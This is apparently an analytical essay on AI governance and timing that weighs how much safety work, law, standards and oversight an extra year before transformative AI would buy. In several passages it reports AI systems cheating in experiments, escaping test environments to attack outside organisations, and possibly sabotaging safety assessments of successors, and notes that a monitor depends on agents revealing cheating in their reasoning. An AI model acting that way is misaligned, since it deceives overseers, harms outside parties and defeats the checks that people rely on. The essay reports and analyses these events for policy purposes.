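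Late systems may also be unreliable helpers. Bowkis and colleagues show that automated research could mislead people even if no AI system intended it to. Sabotage would add to the problem, because a misaligned system could pass an unsafe successor as safe. The danger grows if each generation of AI assesses the next. With a 5% chance of a serious error in each assessment, the chance of at least one over ten generations is about 40%. Anthropic's monitor found attempted cheating in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts in the August experiment, but it relied on the agents' tendency to reveal their cheating in their written reasoning, which Anthropic warns future models may not do.

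The late period could also be very short. If AI systems take over AI research and progress speeds up sharply, the systems researchers are studying could be out of date within weeks. Three weeks at the speed of Phase 2a would remove about 7% of the remaining risk, little more than an ordinary year of Phase 1 would. Sonnet 5's 60-hour project suggests that some work would fit into a few weeks, but people would still need time to understand the results and decide what to do. A fast takeoff therefore makes an extra year at the end more valuable, but it also makes it dangerous to leave work until then without a firm plan for getting that year.

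Developers who hurry toward AGI so that they can pause later cannot be sure that they will pause. Hurrying benefits them only if they do, and commercial and military pressure to continue may be at its highest by then. Bostrom notes that the leading developer's advantage is at most a few months, far less than the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in the model.

Bostrom's assumed speeds give a rough idea of how likely the pause has to be for hurrying to be worthwhile. The example again starts with a risk of 20% and a launch in five years. Reaching AGI 1.3 years early and launching at once leaves a risk of 16.5%, about one percentage point more than spending all five years on Phase 1. Pausing instead leaves 8.6%. Hurrying is worthwhile if it creates more than about a 14% chance of a pause that wouldn't otherwise happen. With the slower speeds of 20% and 10% a year, the chance would have to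 be about 41%. If developers are equally likely to pause whether AGI arrives early or late, hurrying only adds risk.

An early pause can also make a late one less likely. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes before there is much to study, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when doing so would do more good.

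## How fast laws, standards and oversight bodies mature

A pause just before transformative AI would need someone with the legal power to order it and inspectors who know what to look for. Governments take years to build up either. Four dates show how long a law takes: when someone proposes it, when lawmakers adopt it, when its duties start to apply, and when an authority first enforces it against a company. The fourth matters most for safety. The first three are easier to establish, and for the main laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, they are:

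| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties apply | Months from proposal to duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | February 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits January 2028) | 11 (audits 23) |

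The EU law took longest partly because it covers far more, from chatbots to medical devices. The state laws apply to only a few companies, and each state could copy the previous state's law.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, and the European Parliament added duties for their developers during negotiations in 2023. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The duties for general-purpose models took effect a year later, but nobody could enforce them for another year.

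That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models now have enforceable duties to address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 101*).

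*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission can use these powers. The Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) and as much access as the developer's own staff have. It can make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the inspectors try. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the European market before opening formal proceedings. But before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

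Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Its duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure, were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the dates changed because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities.

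The same regulation that postponed one set of safeguards in July 2026 also strengthened the AI Office. The office now supervises products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, including most well-known chatbots. It can inspect business premises in the EU, and it can charge a company that refuses to cooperate up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

### State laws in the United States

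Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt at an AI safety law, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill would have required independent audits from January 2026. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which does not require audits. It requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

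New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to California's law and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The RAISE Act's deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

Illinois moved fastest, probably taking about five months from proposal to signature. BillTrack50 dates SB 315 to January 2025, but its *IL SB3312* lists a bill with the same title that was introduced in February 2026 and never got past committee. Legislators probably put the newer bill's text into SB 315. The resulting law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

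Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its disclosure and whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, but its safety framework and audit requirements start on 1 January 2028, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

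Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national standard. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them similar enough to form one in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the Illinois law as another piece of a growing patchwork. For safety purposes, the first view seems more accurate, because a company that has to pass an audit in Illinois can hardly run a second, unaudited safety programme for the other 49 states.

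Levi and colleagues describe the audits as checks on whether a developer complies with the law, and much of the law requires the developer to write a framework and keep to it. An auditor can therefore find that a company followed its plan without finding that the plan was good enough.

### How technical standards are made

Laws usually state goals, such as adequate risk management, and leave the details to technical standards. In Europe, a joint committee of two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for high-risk AI. Delegates from more than 20 countries draft a text and negotiate until they broadly agree. National standards bodies then comment and vote on it in a stage called the enquiry, and normally vote once more before publication.

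After the standard is published, the Commission checks whether it matches the law and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. From then on, companies that follow the standard have a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities must assume they meet the legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

The European Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. It later extended the deadline to August 2026, according to a presentation in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The presentation attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the subject, the time it takes to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

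In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed to skip the final vote on key AI standards if the enquiry went well, a measure they called exceptional and temporary (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). As a result, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of each standard, so the first version will come out with known complaints unresolved.

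The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning how a company documents, controls and maintains its AI systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. It took legal effect three years and five months after the Commission's request.

The other standards are further behind. The draft risk management standard went out for enquiry in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). The cybersecurity standard did too, more than eight months late, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists its publication date as January 2027. The standard on logging (keeping records of what an AI system does) reached enquiry more than fifteen months late, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* lists its publication date as 30 May 2027. If the Commission then takes three months to approve it, as it did for EN 18286, companies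 will have about three months to adopt it before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Another delay as long as the last would push the logging standard well past that date and give lawmakers the same reason to postpone the duties again.

None of these standards was written with an AI takeover in mind. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists critical infrastructure, hiring and law enforcement among the areas they cover. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted in a little over nine months and published in July 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers are expected to set risk thresholds in advance, test their models against them and report serious incidents. The code was much faster to write than the standards because its drafters didn't need consensus among national delegations.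 It also has less legal force, since such codes don't give a presumption of conformity (Regulation 2026/1744).

General standards also exist, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A company can satisfy both without showing that a model is below any particular level of danger. Frontier AI has no settled standard that requires this because researchers don't yet agree on how to measure the danger, and a year of drafting wouldn't produce one unless the science of evaluation also improved.

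### Government testers

In June 2023 the British government had one full-time researcher on frontier AI, according to Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce that became UK AISI. The institute opened that November, and by 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. In late 2024 it ran its first joint pre-release tests with its American counterpart, on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 2026 it was running long hacking exercises on simulated networks and alignment tests on unreleased models.

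The July exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real people showed that the institute's ability to run dangerous tests had grown faster than its ability to contain them. The institute has also lost some of its alignment team to Resolution.

The American institute started at the same time but stayed much smaller, with only 10 full-time equivalent staff by McAleese's count. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. Its director left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. In June the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus toward national security and competitiveness.

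Both institutes need the companies' consent to access their models, even though one of them has more experience of testing frontier models than any other government body. The EU's AI Office can compel access, but it is newer to the work and has had that power for four months. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the office has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 are in its AI safety unit.

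The European Commission also took about a year to recruit outside advisers. It began looking for 60 experts for a scientific panel in June 2025 (MLex, *Applications open for experts to EU’s AI Scientific Panel*, 2025) and appointed them on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). SB 53 took only slightly longer to go from introduction to entry into force.

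### Company safety frameworks

Company frameworks came before most of these laws. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each lists dangerous abilities to test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if a model has them.

Later versions of AI companies' safety policies are more detailed, but some are also weaker. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, no longer commits the company to pause regardless of what competitors do, but it adds regular public risk reports. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google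 DeepMind instead broadened its policy in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and the possibility of a model resisting shutdown.

California's SB 53 now gives these documents legal weight, which makes revisions to them more important. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but it can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California will therefore enforce the revised framework, which a year of company experience may have made either better or less demanding.

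### Arrival at the end of 2027 or the end of 2028

Suppose transformative AI arrives on 31 December 2027, or exactly a year later, and no legislature changes anything in the meantime. These safeguards would be in force:

| Safeguard | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models, with fines and compulsory access | Enforceable for 17 months | Enforceable for 29 months |
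| EU rules for high-risk uses | In force for 4 weeks | In force for 13 months |
| EU rules for AI in regulated products | Not in force | In force for 5 months |
| California: frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection | In force for 2 years | In force for 3 years |
| New York: frameworks, incident reports | In force for 1 year | In force for 2 years |
| Illinois: disclosure, whistleblower protection | In force for 1 year | In force for 2 years |
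| Illinois: frameworks, annual independent audits | Not in force | In force for 1 year |

The extra year adds two entries, and only the Illinois audits have much to do with takeover risk. Those audits begin on 1 January 2028, so in theory a one-day delay would bring nearly all of the benefit.

A new duty takes time to start working. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but formal proceedings under them seem unlikely to begin before December 2026, sixteen months later. If the Illinois audits take as long to become effective, they will be working properly in about May 2029. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2028, the first round of audits will be over, but auditors will still be learning what to ask for and companies will still be testing how much they can withhold. Even so, that round would be better than nothing, because SB 315 sets rules for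 access and publication, whereas METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report took place on Anthropic's terms.

The extra year also leaves time for laws that don't exist yet to take effect. If a state introduced an audit bill in January 2027 and kept to Illinois's timetable, the first audits would start in December 2028. Delaying transformative AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2028 would therefore leave just enough time for those audits to begin.

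The largest gap is in government power over internal development and use, and it will remain after both dates. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market doesn't stop a company from using that model internally, and the state laws require plans and reports without setting a level of risk at which development has to stop. BillTrack50's summary of SB 315 does say that a framework must address risks from internal use. But if the first transformative system is used for research inside the company that built it during its early months, someone in government might know about it by the end of 2028 and still have no clear power to intervene.

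### The Commission's response to the 2026 incidents

Incidents at two AI companies tested the EU's new powers almost immediately. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

The Commission first used its powers less than four weeks after they took effect, sending questions to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). These requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). The AI Office's safety unit, which has to read the answers, has just over 40 people, or little more than one per company.

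OpenAI and Anthropic had both volunteered documents about the incidents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel also helped the Office by holding a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and whether people can still monitor AI models, according to the European Commission.

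The process then slowed. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said in early December that the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Five months after the first disclosure, neither company had faced a formal investigation or a fine under the Act. Anthropic had meanwhile gone from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If METR's 3.6-month doubling time held over those five months, the time horizon of leading models grew by a factor of about 2.6.

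Several lawyers doubt that the Act covers the two incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during testing. Stanciuc's report mentions a possible way around this, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest after a company has a dangerous system but before it releases it, which is when a late pause would have to happen.

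Even so, a company that gives the Commission misleading answers now risks a fine, whereas in the summer of 2025 the Commission could only have asked for this information. Lawmakers would also at least learn from a court decision on the research exemption what they need to change. A year of disputes like this one helps a law mature, though it produces little safety while the disputes last.

### When rules weaken

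Governments can also weaken or remove safeguards as time passes. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. New York's governor softened the RAISE Act before signing it, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems weeks before they were due to take effect.

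The state laws face the same danger. In 2025 some members of Congress tried to block states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the plan. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Levi and colleagues note that Illinois passed SB 315 despite the administration's strong opposition to such laws. A single act of Congress could still override the laws of all three states.

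Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a one-in-five chance that Congress or the courts strike down the state laws. California's and New York's reporting duties would then have an 80% chance of still being in force at the end of 2027 and a 64% chance at the end of 2028. Over the same year, the chance that Illinois's audits are in force would rise from zero to 64%. The extra year probably still helps, because audits are a stronger safeguard than reports, but by much less than the table of dates suggests. If the yearly chance were one in two, the audits would have only a 25% chance of being in force at the end of 2028, and the chance of keeping the reporting duties would fall from 50% to 25%.

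AI also advances considerably while laws are taking effect. Audits under SB 315 start eighteen months after its signing, and at METR's current rate the time horizon would grow about thirtyfold in that period. It would grow more than twentyfold during the sixteen-month postponement of the EU's high-risk rules. This affects detailed rules most, because drafters write them for the systems they know. A logging standard that experts began to draft in 2023 will first apply to the AI agents of 2027, which may work in large teams and write most of their own software.

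Broad powers last longer than narrow ones. The European Commission's right to inspect any general-purpose model doesn't depend on how capable the model is or how it works, so it won't need rewriting for the systems of 2028. But the Commission will need enough people who understand those systems, and AI companies and newly funded research groups are trying to hire the same people.

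## Whether safety effort follows the calendar or AI capability

Most of the estimates so far assume that the safety field grows by some percentage each year, whatever AI can do at the time. But people may join the field, fund it or pass laws because they have seen what AI can do. If so, slower AI progress also delays these responses, and an extra year adds less safety work than those estimates imply.

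### Two rules

The number of people working on safety depends only on the date under the calendar rule, and only on how capable the best visible AI systems are under the capability rule.

Take the earlier example of 600 researchers with transformative AI five years away, and divide the path into five capability levels that each last a year. The field grows by 21% from each level to the next. On this path the two rules give the same numbers. If progress slows evenly so that the path takes six years, each level lasts 1.2 years and the rules come apart:

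| Researcher-years | Five-year path | Six years, calendar rule | Six years, capability rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 4,554 | 6,110 (+34%) | 5,464 (+20%) |
| Effort while AI is at the final level | 1,286 | 1,813 (+41%) | 1,543 (+20%) |

If safety effort follows the calendar, the field keeps growing and has 1,556 people in the sixth year. If it follows AI capability, the field never has more than 1,286 people, but they get longer to work at each capability level. Making the path 20% longer then adds 20% to the effort at every level, however sharply people react to better AI. Under the calendar rule, the gain in total effort depends on how fast the field grows. It is also 20% with no growth, but 58% with growth of 50% a year.

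In the earlier power-law model, with all past research counted, the extra year removes about 9% of the remaining risk under the calendar rule and 5.6% under the capability rule. A speed-up also does less harm under the capability rule, where shortening the path from five years to four loses 911 researcher-years, compared with 1,286 under the calendar rule.

### Papers and organisations

Alignment research was growing quickly before most people had used a capable AI system. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found a significant increase in publications from 2015 onwards. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) counted preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers share work in progress. The yearly total rose from under 20 in 2017 to over 400 in 2022, or roughly 80% a year, and the count ended months before ChatGPT came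 out in November 2022.

Researchers were working on safety before ChatGPT, but they may still have been responding to capability, because specialists had seen GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, when few other people were paying attention. A rule that safety effort follows capability therefore has to specify who can see the capability.

The count also has flaws. The Alignment Forum only opened in 2018, so some of the growth probably came from people posting work there that they would once have shared elsewhere. The number of preprints dropped sharply after 2019, but Kirchner and colleagues suspected their collection was missing papers. They trained a classifier to find them, and with those papers included, preprints had grown about as fast as forum posts. But when given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers had merely cited, the classifier ranked the alignment paper higher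 only about 75% of the time.

AI research overall was also growing fast. The number of AI preprints rose about tenfold every six years, or 47% a year, according to *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020). *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that academic AI papers increased by 44% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Growth in safety papers is evidence of special concern about safety only if it is faster than the growth in AI papers overall. Counts from the last year or two are also harder to interpret because AI agents now help write papers.

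Organisations that work on policy and advocacy fit the capability rule better. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* notes that their growth seemed to speed up around 2023, although a straight line also fits the data well. The change is clearer in the founding dates in its tables, where 6 non-technical organisations date from 2021–22 and 18 from 2023–24. The number of technical organisations founded in the same periods barely changed, from 23 to 25.

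Politicians and donors to policy work probably reacted to ChatGPT, while technical researchers had reacted to earlier models. But the non-technical table omits organisations that had closed by 2025, so it undercounts those that existed in earlier years. One of the 18 organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, dates from 2000 and is in the later group because it switched from research to advocacy. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had become major funders of AI safety, also went bankrupt nineteen days before ChatGPT's release. Without that loss of funding, there might have been more new technical groups in 2023 too.

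### Public concern

Public concern about AI affects whether governments pay for safety work and pass laws. Few polls have asked the same question about AI over many years, as Our World in Data points out. The longest useful series is in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, which gives the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI.

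In April 2023, 46% of people polled by YouGov were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% in YouGov's poll that November, 36% in a late 2024 survey with the same wording (MarketingProfs, *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*), and 45% in YouGov's poll at the start of April 2026 (YouGov, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar dip and recovery in the share who think AI does more harm than good. Workers' fear of losing their jobs or hours to AI has hardly changed in YouGov's polls.

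| Share of Americans | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, MarketingProfs) | | | 46%, then 43% | 36% | | 45% |
| Workers concerned about their own job or hours (YouGov) | | | 35% | 34–35% | 35% | 36% |

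Pew's figure jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and then stayed flat for three years, which fits neither rule. Under the calendar rule, it would have risen steadily, and under the capability rule, it would have risen faster each year. METR's time horizon grew more than thirtyfold over those three flat years, even at its older, slower doubling rate. ChatGPT probably changed opinion more because millions of people could try it than because it was much better than the models OpenAI already sold to programmers.

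Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, was so good at hacking that Anthropic limited it to selected organisations in April 2026, so very few people could try it. Pew Research Center (2026) ran its next poll in late June and found a 2-point rise since 2025, which is within the margin of error. YouGov's polling ended on 2 April, before the model's launch, so the recovery in its figure can't be a reaction to the launch.

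### The warnings of September 2026

The largest burst of attention so far followed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, when he warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. It was the lead story in issue #81 of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026). *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares its reach with that of earlier warnings. Coxon got more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in May 2024 and about 1 million in two days for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026.

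If attention followed capability, Sharma's warning should have reached more people than Leike's, because AI had improved a great deal in between. It seems to have reached fewer, though two days of views can't be fairly compared with a running total. Capability did rise again between February and September 2026, but Lichtenberg has other explanations for the jump in attention. Opinion had turned against data centres in February and March, which gave Coxon an audience already hostile to the industry. There may also have been an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is little evidence either way about whether Coxon was right.

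Opinion moved much less than attention did. The share of Americans who think AI has a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which is within the margin of error, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. This figure is not comparable with YouGov's 45% from April, because YouGov asked about the end of the human race, which is more extreme than a possible threat to survival.

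The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Both groups lived through the same three years and the same model releases, so neither the date nor AI capability can explain the difference between them.

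Most people with this concern also don't treat it as a priority. In October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). In a poll a few months earlier, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026)). Politicians have more reason to respond to voters' top issues than to their other concerns.

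### Why the data can't settle it

Capability has grown at a fairly steady exponential rate for most of the period, and this makes the two rules nearly impossible to tell apart. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019. If the number of researchers grew by 21% a year over the same period, then

effort = constant × (time horizon)^0.16

describes the growth exactly as well as "21% a year" does. No amount of data from those years could show which description is right.

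The recent acceleration makes the two predictions a little easier to tell apart. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the capability formula predicts that the field will grow by about 45% a year, while the calendar rule still predicts 21%. A new headcount in 2027 could start to show which fits better, though it might not yet include people who decided to retrain in 2026.

Safety funding has already more than tripled in a year, which seems to support the view that safety effort follows AI capability. Some of that money exists because AI companies have become so valuable, so donors may be giving more because they are richer rather than more worried. The distinction hardly matters for the value of an extra year, because slower AI progress would delay both the growth in donors' wealth and the growth in their concern.

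Other causes of safety effort, such as the collapse of FTX, don't depend on AI capability. Advocates and training programmes were at work for years before ChatGPT, and they can make the field grow even while capability stands still. Incidents depend partly on capability. For example, the OpenAI and Anthropic models that got out of their test environments in July 2026 had to be capable enough to do it, but the timing depended on human error. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reported these incidents alongside open letters and nationwide protests against data centres, so later concern could have several causes from that month alone.

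### What would separate the two rules

A long stall in capability would be the clearest test. If the best models stayed at one level for two years, a field of 1,000 people would grow to about 1,460 under the calendar rule and stay at 1,000 under the capability rule. Nobody has seen such a stall since the field became large enough to measure.

Comparing countries can show how much other factors affect safety effort, though it can't replace observing a stall in AI capability. Britain and the United States had access to much the same models in 2023 and founded their testing institutes at the same time, yet the British one became several times larger. A difference that large must come from politics and budgets. A better test of capability's effect would compare places that have a model with places where it is unavailable or released months later, because the date would be the same and only exposure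 to the model would differ.

Staff at AI companies see new models before anyone else. More than 1,100 of them signed a letter in favour of pacing development in July 2026, two months before the public took up the subject. We would expect this if safety effort follows AI capability, but the employees may also have acted earlier because they know more about AI than most people and had just learned of the escapes.

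We can also compare subfields. Mythos Preview was a much bigger advance in hacking than in biology. If effort follows capability, work on AI and cybersecurity should have grown faster after April 2026 than work on AI and biological weapons. If both grew at the same rate, general alarm or the supply of money is a better explanation.

### When attention fades

Both rules assume that people who start to care about AI safety keep caring. If attention comes in bursts and then fades, a slower path to transformative AI may add almost no safety effort.

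Suppose each new capability level causes one alarming event, and the attention that follows halves every six months. Each event then produces the same total attention however far apart the events are. If the path to transformative AI takes a fifth longer, the same attention is spread over more time, so its average level falls by a sixth. The only gain is that attention to the final event lasts slightly longer before transformative AI arrives.

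The polls partly support this. YouGov's figure fell by 10 points in the twenty months after April 2023, and Gallup's fell by 9 points between 2023 and 2025, both while AI was improving quickly. But Pew's figure didn't fall, and the other two later recovered, so people may have kept their opinion of AI while thinking about it less often.

Fading attention matters less if it has already produced lasting institutions. Britain's AI Security Institute, created during the 2023 burst of attention, kept growing through 2024 while public concern fell. Many of the 18 policy organisations from 2023–24 have probably also outlasted the concern that helped them start. A slower path gives people more time to turn each burst of attention into lasting institutions, but only if they act before interest is gone.

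It is too early to say how long the attention from September 2026 will last. The newsletter's next issues led with a new dialogue between the US and China and an accord that six AI companies signed at the White House, and by 27 October its lead story was AI-driven cyberattacks. A later issue reported that the midterm elections had favoured candidates who back AI regulation (Center for AI Safety). Cyberattacks may keep people interested in AI longer than warnings about the future would, but they may also pull effort away from takeover risk.

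### Showing people capable AI sooner

Some people also use the capability rule to defend releasing AI early, or even developing it faster. They argue that if people respond only to what they can see, seeing capable AI sooner will make them start preparing sooner.

Whether getting through the early capability levels faster increases safety effort depends on whether transformative AI also arrives sooner. On the five-year path, if a company's efforts shorten the first two levels from two years to one and transformative AI still arrives after five years, the last three levels take four years instead of three. Total effort under the capability rule then rises by 9%, to 4,966 researcher-years, and effort at the final level rises by a third. If transformative AI also arrives a year sooner, total effort falls by 15% and effort at the final level does not increase.

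If reaching the third level a year early brings transformative AI forward by more than about 4.6 months, the field does less work in total. Early success usually attracts investment and shows rivals what is possible, so it would be surprising if transformative AI came forward by less than six months. Under the calendar rule, people don't respond to the early exposure, so any move forward in the final date is a loss.

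The argument is much stronger when applied to openness, because a company that shows outsiders a model it has already built can prompt the response earlier without training anything new. But a demonstration also informs competitors, and it can attract investment. ChatGPT both alarmed governments and drew in investors.

### From concern to skill and law

Even a prompt response takes a long time to become useful. A newcomer needs 12 to 18 months to train, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models became enforceable 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Only people who already have the skills can act at once. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to progress fairly gradually and people to make it safe, warned in September 2026 of a possible loss of control "in the very near term" and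 joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. But he had already been publishing on AI safety for a decade, so his move didn't add an expert to the field.

The delay in responding makes an extra year more valuable than the capability rule alone implies. Suppose an alarming system appears two years before transformative AI, and training experts or passing rules in response takes 18 months. The new experts or rules are then in place for six months before transformative AI arrives. If slower progress makes the two-year gap a fifth longer, or 2.4 years, they are in place for nearly 11 months, which is 80% more. If the gap is only one year to begin with, the response comes too late in both cases.

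Slower progress also makes the response go out of date less quickly. If METR's time horizon grew a fifth more slowly than it does now, it would rise about 47-fold in two years instead of 100-fold.

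## How the means of delay changes what a year buys

A year of delay could come from a shortage of chips, a company's decision to wait or a treaty between governments, and these differ in what continues during that year. If chip factories keep running, developers end the year with far more computing power than they started with. If researchers keep inventing algorithms, developers also have better methods. And if rivals keep going, the world may get no delay, because one of them could build transformative AI first.

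### Slower progress and fewer chips

AI progress might slow without anyone deciding to slow it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that computing power will grow more slowly as projects get bigger and take longer to finish, and as investors wait to see returns before funding the next expansion. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled how this would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on computing power and algorithms, and spending on computing power also improves algorithms. Because computing power and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional. If computing power grew half as fast, a horizon that now doubles every 3.6 months would double every 7.2 months.

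The model rules out runaway software progress, in which AI keeps improving itself without more chips. That assumption looks weaker than in 2025. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

In a slowdown of this kind, nobody holds anything back, so no stock of unused chips or algorithms builds up. Legislators, safety researchers and rivals all keep working. But the extra time is spread evenly across the whole path to transformative AI, so little of it comes near the end. Nobody can count on the slowdown lasting either, because one discovery could end it.

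Governments could produce something similar by limiting how many chips factories make. When the limit ended, developers would still have to build factories and data centres, so capability wouldn't rise suddenly. The limit would also hurt safety work, because experiments on large models and constant monitoring of AI agents both need chips.

### Capping research instead of chips

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes letting companies keep their chips but limiting how they use them. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, independent auditors would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make AI more capable. In one example, a company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research, such as safety, shifts to 19%, 51% and 11%. Safety research could then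 have almost three times as much computing power, and the company would have more to sell.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the burst of progress expected once AI takes over AI research, by about a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up a more lasting arrangement. IFP, a Washington think tank, instead proposes a version that takes effect only if automated AI research crosses a threshold for severe risk. It would then give companies incentives to shift chips and staff to other work, such as new applications.

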